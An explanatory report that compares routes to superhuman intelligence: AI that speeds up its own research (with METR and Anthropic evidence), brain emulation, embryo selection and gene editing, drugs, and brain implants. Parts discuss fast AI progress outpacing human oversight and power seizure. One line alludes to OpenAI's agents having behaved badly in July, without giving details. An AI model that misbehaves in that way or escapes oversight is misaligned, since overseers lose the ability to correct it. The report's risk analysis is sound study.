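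METR tested AI agents on the task from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training code and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. This is evidence of diminishing returns on a problem that experts had already studied thoroughly, and the same agents would probably do better on a neglected one.

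The loop could also work for some abilities and not others. Training improves AI fastest where answers are easy to check, as in software and mathematics, so AI might advance rapidly in those fields without becoming much better at running a business or judging people. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would limit the economic effects but is less reassuring about safety, because success at breaking into computers is also easy to check.

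The supply of hardware can also grow. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and this could sustain an acceleration that better methods alone could not. This loop is slower because it requires building data centres and power stations, and opponents can block their construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

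### How long one cycle takes

AI has by far the shortest cycle of any intelligence-related technology. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. These dates show that a new model can be ready within a month or two of the last. At two months each, ten cycles would take 20 months. The dates don't prove, however, that each model helped much with the next.

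Genetic selection could in principle form a loop as well, if the unusually able people it produced went on to improve the methods of selection. But a child chosen as an embryo needs more than 20 years to become a scientist, so ten cycles would take over two centuries. Drugs and brain implants avoid this wait, but each new version needs trials on human volunteers, which usually take years.

Progress through brain emulation might start slowly and then speed up. An emulated scientist would be a program, so engineers could copy it or run it on faster chips. At first, the supply of hardware would limit progress. Making the emulation cleverer would require understanding how the brain works. If emulated scientists worked that out, they could improve their own intelligence, and the process would start to resemble AI improving itself.

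The slower technologies could still contribute to the fast loop. A generation of cleverer engineers might spend their careers building AI.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research from level 0, where AI has no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, but none was at level 5.

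Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Anthropic's product was therefore grading its own contribution, and although the rise is too large for this to explain all of it, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

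Even a perfect index would not show how much faster research had become. Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive, but science as a whole has slowed down by most measures.

Surveys ask about speed directly but are less reliable. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers to an informal poll and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing. Such caution is justified, since an influential 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI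 tools slowed them down.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn the available evidence into a test. They first estimated the return to research, which is closely related to r. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. They assumed that this efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the return about 1.

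They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past evidence, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent a point. They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over the 16 points that Claude had gained since February 2025, that gain comes to 9 per cent a point. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

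In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam also concluded in September that the loop was too weak, and estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. That shortfall is much larger than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, but most of the difference could come from the survey. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those gains in the same calculation gives 2 to 4 per cent a point, which would leave the loop roughly four to seven times too weak.

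Other inputs move the result in the opposite direction. Published estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5 times, for the early training of small models, to ten times, for the whole process. If research inputs triple each year, these estimates imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1, which span nearly the whole range in the table above. The tenfold figure would also lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would pass the test. The calculation therefore helps show what to measure, but it can't settle the question. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

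The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

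METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. This undercuts one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 because it covers newer models, including unreleased ones.

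The estimate is still fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

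A doubled pace also doesn't mean that r is above 1. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and then stops becoming more useful to them, progress will stay at twice the old speed. Anthropic was also adding computers throughout, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more of them. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and isn't confident in that conclusion.

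### What speed would change

The speed of AI progress would affect how well people could respond to it. The economist Noah Smith doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters much, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman by 2040 with or without one. He may be right about where AI ends up, but during an explosion, a fault that researchers could find and fix in two years might pass through several generations of models in six months. A company or country with a small lead could also pull far ahead, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

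There might not be much warning. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The first signs would appear inside companies, which mostly choose for themselves what to publish.

Narayanan sees the remaining human work as a safeguard as well as a delay, because each decision a person has to make is a chance to notice that something is wrong. A company that automated the whole process would lose the safeguard along with the delay. OpenAI, which is working towards an automated researcher, says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

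## Copying a human brain into a computer

Brain emulation is much less advanced than AI, and nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. The modern research programme dates from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They distinguished an emulation, which produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the diarist's actual memory, or report that there was none.

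To build an emulation, engineers have to scan a brain to find out which cells connect to which, and how strongly. Neuroscientists also have to find the rules by which those cells respond to signals and change with experience. Without these rules, even a perfect scan would not be enough, because it would show how the cells are connected but not what they do.

### Scanning the wiring

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. It has well over a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To see these synapses, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Scanning destroys the brain, so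 researchers who later found they had missed something important would need another one.

The images take up an enormous amount of space. At one point every 10 nanometres in each direction, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points. A brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, at two bytes a point, would produce

$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 2 = 2.4\times10^{21} \text{ bytes},$$

which would fill 2.4 billion one-terabyte drives. The wiring map itself is far smaller. If 100 bits are enough to describe a synapse, the whole map would fit on about 2,000 drives.

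Correcting the software's mistakes has been the slowest step. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years. Schons reports that a new tracing program from Google Research cuts the human work about eightyfold. Another recent method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. Researchers can also dye the swollen tissue to show which proteins it contains. Electron microscopes reveal little about these proteins, which affect how each synapse works.

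### Finding the rules

Neuroscientists know most about what a neuron does within milliseconds, and have spent decades testing equations for how incoming signals add up until the cell fires. Over seconds, repeated signals temporarily strengthen or weaken a synapse. Over minutes and hours, learning makes longer-lasting changes to its strength, and over days the brain grows some synapses and removes others.

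The biggest gap is in the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, because nobody can observe these changes in enough detail. The methods that show a synapse's structure most clearly destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot use them to image the same synapse twice. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a living brain. Lasting changes also depend on genes, hormones, sleep and the production of new proteins, and current models include very little of this.

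An emulation without these rules might finish a sentence, but it would not remember the conversation the next day. Slightly wrong rules could be harder to notice, because the emulation might seem right for the first hour and then slowly become a different person. Small chemical errors could matter, since benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories while leaving most of the brain's wiring in place.

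Even over short periods, a wiring map is an incomplete guide to how signals travel between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments on the worm *C. elegans* in which researchers used light to activate individual neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

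### How far the animal models have come

The table shows the position in September 2025, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80 per cent, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain, too coarsely to separate every cell |
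| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 per cent of the brain, partly corrected | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Small samples from patients |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet one of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, covers only 136 of its 300 neurons and reproduces little more than a zigzag crawl. Schons responds that the worm is unusually hard to record because its body bends and twists under the microscope. That is a fair explanation, but it implies that the wiring alone was not enough. A different kind of model, which learned statistical patterns from recordings of 284 worms, could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

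The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from a map of the fly's wiring. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Wiring therefore seems to explain a good deal about simple reflexes. But the model's neurons did not fire until stimulated, and the model could not reproduce learning, flight or courtship.

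Studies of zebrafish larvae may show how wiring relates to activity within a single brain. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, then scanned the same larva's brain. The team expected to finish mapping its wiring in 2026.

Nobody can repeat this for a whole mouse brain, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that scientists will have to predict how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do. It will also be hard to tell whether such predictions are right. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, inferring the wiring largely from which branches passed close together. The model's activity looked realistic, but critics pointed out that many different settings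 could produce the same activity. For now, the field is held back more by a lack of data than of computing power.

### Costs and dates

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fly's could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, so human emulation might not arrive until the late 2090s.

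These are one expert's judgements, and his cost estimate for a human brain looks low even by his own reckoning. Schons puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so his total depends on prices falling a long way. Cost estimates for a mouse map have already fallen. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report put the human labour of correcting one at $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole project at up to 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse map could be finished in about five years for $100 million.

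The computing requirements are also uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can handle that many simple units, but it did not come close to reproducing a person's mind.

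One analyst's rough calculation from 2026, made with AI help, is that each human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and could run at up to five times human speed. Memory is the limiting factor, because the state of all the synapses might take up 3.5 million gigabytes and each chip holds 80, which gives a little over 40,000 chips. The lower figure assumes that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown. Renting the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These figures depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 calculations a second if simple firing neurons are enough, and 10^22 if a model must follow the electrical activity within each cell.

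The analyst expects no human emulation before the mid-2040s unless advanced AI speeds up the work. That date relies heavily on Schons's research, so it does not independently support his date. Even with superhuman AI, the analyst thinks the work would probably take around a year or more, because laboratory neurons need months to mature and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before a human.

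### How emulation could lead to catastrophe

Emulation research could be dangerous before anyone finished an emulation. Learning how brains learn might help developers build AI that uses the same methods without having human motives, which would strengthen the feedback loop in AI research. The 2026 analyst thinks this effect is small, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. The estimate is based on how little neuroscience has contributed to recent AI. It is reasonable for an average project, but discovering how people learn so much from so few examples could speed up AI far more.

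Finished emulations could displace people economically. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considered what might happen if they became cheap. An employer who needed a thousand engineers could train one and copy her. Copies would compete for work until wages fell close to the cost of the hardware, which might be much less than a human needs to live on. Hanson expected typical emulations to think about a thousand times faster than people, and the economy to double every month or so, while biological humans lived on their investments.

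Humanity's survival would then depend on whether the emulations respected human property. Hanson thought they would have good reason to, because their own contracts would rely on the same laws. But an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and no legal system has had to withstand growth that fast. If the emulations displaced humanity, the size of the loss would depend partly on whether the emulations were conscious, which nobody knows how to determine.

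At the analyst's central figure of $40,000 an hour, human-speed work would cost $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, 40 to 200 times what a senior professional earns. That would make Hanson's economy impossible today. However, the figure is based on today's chips, and the technology is probably decades away. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If missing data delays emulation while chips keep improving, the first working emulation could be cheap to copy and run at high speed from the start. But AI may be even cheaper by then, which would give employers little reason to use emulations.

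An emulation's values might also drift. Errors in the learning rules could change its personality over months, and so could years of work without a body, a family or any rest. An owner who kept the most obedient copies and deleted those that objected would change the population's values even if no single copy changed. Copying would also multiply any fault, so if one official would obey a terrible order, 100,000 copies of him might all do the same.

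For the same reason, emulation could help a small group seize power. A ruler with an emulation of one capable and loyal officer could staff a whole security service with copies of him. The ruler could also have himself copied to continue his rule after his death. This route also needs a lot of hardware. By the analyst's estimate, 1 per cent of the AI chips likely to exist in 2027 could run only about 50 emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines, and destabilising if computing power is easy to steal. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that protecting the machines would be difficult.

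### Whether an emulation would be safer than AI

Some researchers would like emulation to come before advanced AI, because an emulation would begin with human motives. People have long experience of judging one another's character, and the laws and friendships that restrain humans might also restrain a copy of one. A laboratory could copy trusted scientists to supervise AI systems, or gradually make one of the copies smarter, hoping to produce a superintelligence that still had a decent person's values. Schons first took up the subject because of hopes like these, but is less certain of them now that AI is advancing so quickly.

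The 2026 analyst finds the safety case for emulation weak. Emulations would probably arrive after advanced AI and cost far more for the same amount of thinking, so they could not do much of the supervising. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Researchers who want to study human values can interview living people or use language models trained on a great deal of moral writing. The analyst also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system that engineers had designed and tested at length.

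That last doubt is the least persuasive, given how OpenAI's agents behaved in July. But the argument from familiarity applies best to an accurate copy of someone whose character other people know. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains, so there will be no original person whom anyone knew. Even an accurate copy of a trusted scientist would be in a situation no human has faced, able to meet thousands of versions of herself and live through years in a few months. She would also keep any human appetite for power, and researchers testing the copy's accuracy would count that as a success.

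## Raising intelligence through genes and drugs

Genetic methods of raising intelligence avoid the hardest part of brain emulation, because researchers don't need to know how a brain works to find which genetic variants are more common among people who do well on intelligence tests. Companies already help parents choose embryos on this basis, though the expected gains are small. Several proposed methods could produce much larger gains, but each depends on a step that nobody has achieved in humans.

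### What IQ measures

An IQ test combines many short tasks, such as completing patterns, defining words and doing mental arithmetic. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, and the score mostly reflects the ability these tasks have in common. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, at 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130.

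IQ predicts school grades and performance at work moderately well. It leaves out specialist knowledge, persistence, honesty and good judgement.

Average IQ scores can rise without any genetic change. *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the study guide to Bostrom's book, reports that they rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. A population's genes can't change that fast, so the causes must lie in how people lived. Possible causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead.

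The IQ scale also means little at the extremes. tsvibt's essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 205, in the hope that they could make AI safe. On the usual bell curve, only one person in a trillion would score that high. Far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived, so there is nobody to calibrate such a test on.

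### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants affect IQ, almost all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much higher or lower people with each variant tend to score. A person's polygenic score is the sum of these estimates for the variants they carry.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used data from 234,569 people to build a polygenic score for IQ. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. A similar score for height explained about 24 per cent in another group.

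These scores can predict IQ without identifying its causes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people also tend to live in similar places and share social circumstances. A variant might therefore be linked to high IQ only because it is common in richer regions. Parents' genes also influence the home they provide. Embryos from one couple have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home, so the predictive power a score gets from these differences between families doesn't help distinguish them. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a guide by the group behind the 2019 study, adds that the scores work considerably worse in non-European populations.

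### Choosing the best of several embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory. It can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain in IQ over the average embryo is

$$c(n) \times 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2}.$$

Here R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains across the population. The formula halves it because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents. Taking the square root converts the variance to a standard deviation, and multiplying by 15 converts that to IQ points. The last term, c(n), is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the mean, on average.

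For ten embryos, c(n) is about 1.54. The essay by tsvibt cites a published score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance. Using 0.12 gives

$$1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{0.06} \approx 5.7 \text{ IQ points}.$$

The table shows the same calculation for other scores and other numbers of embryos.

| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 per cent | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
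| 12 per cent | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 33 per cent | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50 per cent | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Karavani and colleagues tested a similar formula by simulating embryos from the DNA of real people. Their 4.3 per cent score gave an average gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and about 3 points from ten. Each extra embryo adds less than the last, so ten times as many increase the gain by only about 60 per cent.

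The bottom two rows are theoretical ceilings. Existing scores rely on common genetic variants, which explain at least 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Using a perfect score of this kind to choose among ten embryos would therefore gain about 9 IQ points.

The 50 per cent row matches an assumption in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that a test could measure them perfectly. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that their simulation of ten million couples gave a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos.

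Real couples should expect a smaller gain than the formula predicts. If a score explains half as much variance between siblings as it does in the wider population, the expected gain falls from 5.7 points to 4. The best embryo may also die in storage, fail to implant or be miscarried. Branwen accounted for such losses using a 2016 score and records from two groups of IVF patients, and estimated a gain of between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Parents who also select for health or height give up some of the gain in IQ.

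The average gain from choosing embryos is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ using a better genetic score for IQ than existed in 2019 to choose among ten embryos. They assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together accounted for every genetic influence. The child's expected IQ was 106, but the plausible range was 88 to 125, and there was about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The team also looked at 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

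### What companies sell

Several American companies now sell polygenic embryo screening. Stein (2026) reported for NPR, in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, that Herasight screens for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

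Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who did no screening would get an average embryo, and the company's whitepaper puts the gain over the average at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. These gains agree with the formula if the score explains 19 per cent of the variance, as Nucleus says it does between siblings.

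The 19 per cent figure is the weaker part of the claim. It comes from Nucleus's own analysis of about 40,000 siblings, all of European ancestry, who had taken a short verbal and numerical reasoning test. The company then adjusted the result upwards because short tests are unreliable. Such adjustments are standard, but their size depends on how unreliable the test is.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors, had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time". Testing the predictions directly will take years, because the first child screened this way as an embryo was born only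 in 2020.

Other start-ups want to edit embryos. Two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced their plans in 2025, and both said their aim was to prevent inherited disease.

### Methods that might produce much larger gains

The simplest way to increase the gain would be to choose from more embryos. Researchers hope to turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which might give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, the best of 500 would be about 11 points above average.

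Lab-grown eggs and sperm would also let scientists repeat the selection, a method called iterated embryo selection. They would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. If each round gained 5.7 points, ten rounds would gain 57 points in five years. That is an upper estimate, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. Shulman and Bostrom noted that the process would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, which would leave the children less closely related to the people who raised them.

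The main obstacle to iterated selection is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have made such reproductive cells in mice, and *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* describes a plan to breed livestock this way. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* gives 2033 as forecasters' median estimate for the first human birth from such cells.

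Chromosome selection would happen earlier than embryo selection. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on a mixture of each pair. In a random embryo, the variants that raise and lower intelligence mostly cancel out, so even the best of ten embryos is only a little above average. Choosing the better chromosome from every pair would avoid this. If we treat the pairs as equal in size and assume that parents pass chromosomes on whole, selecting with the 12 per cent score would give a gain of about 20 points in one generation. But nobody can yet read the DNA of an egg or sperm without destroying it, or assemble a chosen set of chromosomes into a healthy human embryo.

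Gene editing would change the DNA directly. Even the strongest common variants known a decade ago shifted IQ by only about half a point, so a gain of 50 points would take at least 100 edits. Each edit could damage the DNA elsewhere. Editors would also need to know which variants affect the brain, whereas a polygenic score can work with variants that lie near the ones that do. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He tried to change only one gene, and the intended change does not appear to have reached every cell.

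Scientists could make many edits more safely in stem cells, where they can discard the cells in which editing fails and multiply one in which it succeeds. The hardest problem is that stem cells in a dish can lose chemical marks on their DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally. These marks, which eggs and sperm carry in particular patterns, control which genes a cell uses. Some genes must be active only in the copy from the mother, and others only in the copy from the father.

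tsvibt's essay describes restoring the right epigenetic marks as the main bottleneck for large genetic gains. Scientists don't fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them. One possible workaround is to use chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right marks. Any method would still need long safety trials, since a baby who seems healthy at birth might develop problems at 40.

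The essay estimates that selection could add more than 50 IQ points once this is solved. The calculation multiplies a very large amount of selection by the accuracy of current scores, which assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in the same way far beyond the range anyone has measured.

### Drugs

Stimulants have much smaller effects. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose before mental tests. Methylphenidate, a common treatment for attention disorders, improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, the first two gains would be about 3 and 2 points, and they would last only until the drug wore off. In a 2023 experiment on 40 volunteers, Bowman and colleagues found that such drugs made people try harder at a difficult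 puzzle but work less effectively.

One explanation is that evolution has had a long time to find simple improvements. If a small change in brain chemistry made people smarter without any drawbacks, it would probably have spread. Some changes may have failed to spread because they used too much energy during famines, and these might be harmless now. Correcting a deficiency also works. For example, adding iodine to salt protects children's brain development. This raises the scores of people who would otherwise have fallen short, but it does little to raise the intelligence of the most able people.

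### Dangers to people and societies

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for one trait can change others. Carmi Lab reports that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism, while Branwen finds that variants for intelligence are mostly associated with better health. Both can be right, and any side effects of a gain of a few IQ points are probably small.

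Farm animals suggest what might happen with much larger gains. After decades of selective breeding, meat chickens weigh more than four times as much as 1950s birds did at the same age, but they are prone to leg and heart problems. So selection can push a trait far beyond its original range, but doing so can harm the rest of the body.

Widespread selection could also reduce the genetic diversity that helps a population survive new diseases. Choosing among a couple's own embryos would hardly affect diversity, but iterated selection would be riskier if thousands of families used embryos bred from the same few donors. A disease to which those children were unusually vulnerable could then harm many of them at once.

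Inequality could produce a caste system if only rich parents could afford large gains in their children's intelligence. Those children might earn more, marry one another and buy further improvements for the next generation. Branwen roughly estimates that simple embryo selection costs $1,000 to $5,000 and iterated selection $1 million to $100 million, though many families could share the cost of iterated selection. A caste system seems unlikely at current gains, because a few IQ points are small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings, and most people will not go through IVF to get them.

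Governments might also force people to take part. In the early twentieth century, the eugenics movement led governments to sterilise people against their will, and Nazi Germany later committed mass murder. A modern state could require screening or offer benefits only to parents who chose approved embryos. It might also select for traits other than intelligence. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that researchers have built scores for criminality and same-sex behaviour. Such scores predict little about any individual, but a government could still use them to decide who is born.

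Most authors see these dangers as grave but not existential, largely because each generation takes so long to grow up that others have time to notice harm and change course. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, though large effects could build up over generations. A gain of 5.7 IQ points is also about how much average scores rose every two decades in the twentieth century. If a programme went badly, its participants could still have children in the usual way with people outside it, and billions of others would be unaffected.

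This reasoning is weaker for iterated selection, which could compress many generations into a few years. A dictatorship that used it to breed obedient subjects might be very hard to overthrow, which would be a form of lock-in if the dictatorship ruled the whole world. However, it would need reliable genetic scores for obedience and the biological advances that iterated selection still requires, and it would have to wait for the children to grow up. Smarter people might also raise or lower the risk from other technologies, and this indirect effect could matter more than any of these dangers.

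### The rules in force

Heritable editing changes DNA in ways that future generations would inherit, and most countries with a policy on it forbid it. In 2020, Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice in general. China jailed He Jiankui for three years and later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering trials of heritable editing.

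In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They cannot enforce it, but their members include many of the scientists and companies with the skills to do such editing.

The law on embryo screening varies much more. The United States has no federal ban on selecting embryos for IQ. Germany generally limits genetic testing of embryos to serious inherited disease and conditions likely to cause miscarriage or stillbirth. Britain allows testing only for serious conditions that its fertility regulator has approved, but some British patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring.

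A ban on gene editing does not necessarily cover iterated selection, which can produce large genetic changes without directly altering DNA. British law separately prohibits iterated selection in clinics by allowing them to use only eggs and sperm that come from a person's ovaries or testes.

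## Connecting brains to computers

Unlike embryo selection, a brain-computer interface works on people who are already alive. Some interfaces stimulate the nervous system. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulation sends regular pulses into the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Other interfaces record brain activity. A headset can pick up the blurred signals of millions of neurons through the skull, while electrodes inside the brain can record individual cells.

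### From neuron to cursor

Suppose a paralysed woman wants to move a cursor to the right and tries to move her hand that way. Neurons in her motor cortex, the area that plans and controls movement, still fire even though the signal never reaches her muscles. Each firing is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second.

The N1 implant, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, picks up these pulses with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each finer than a hair. A robot inserts the threads because they are delicate and have to miss the brain's blood vessels, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). The implant sends its readings wirelessly to a computer.

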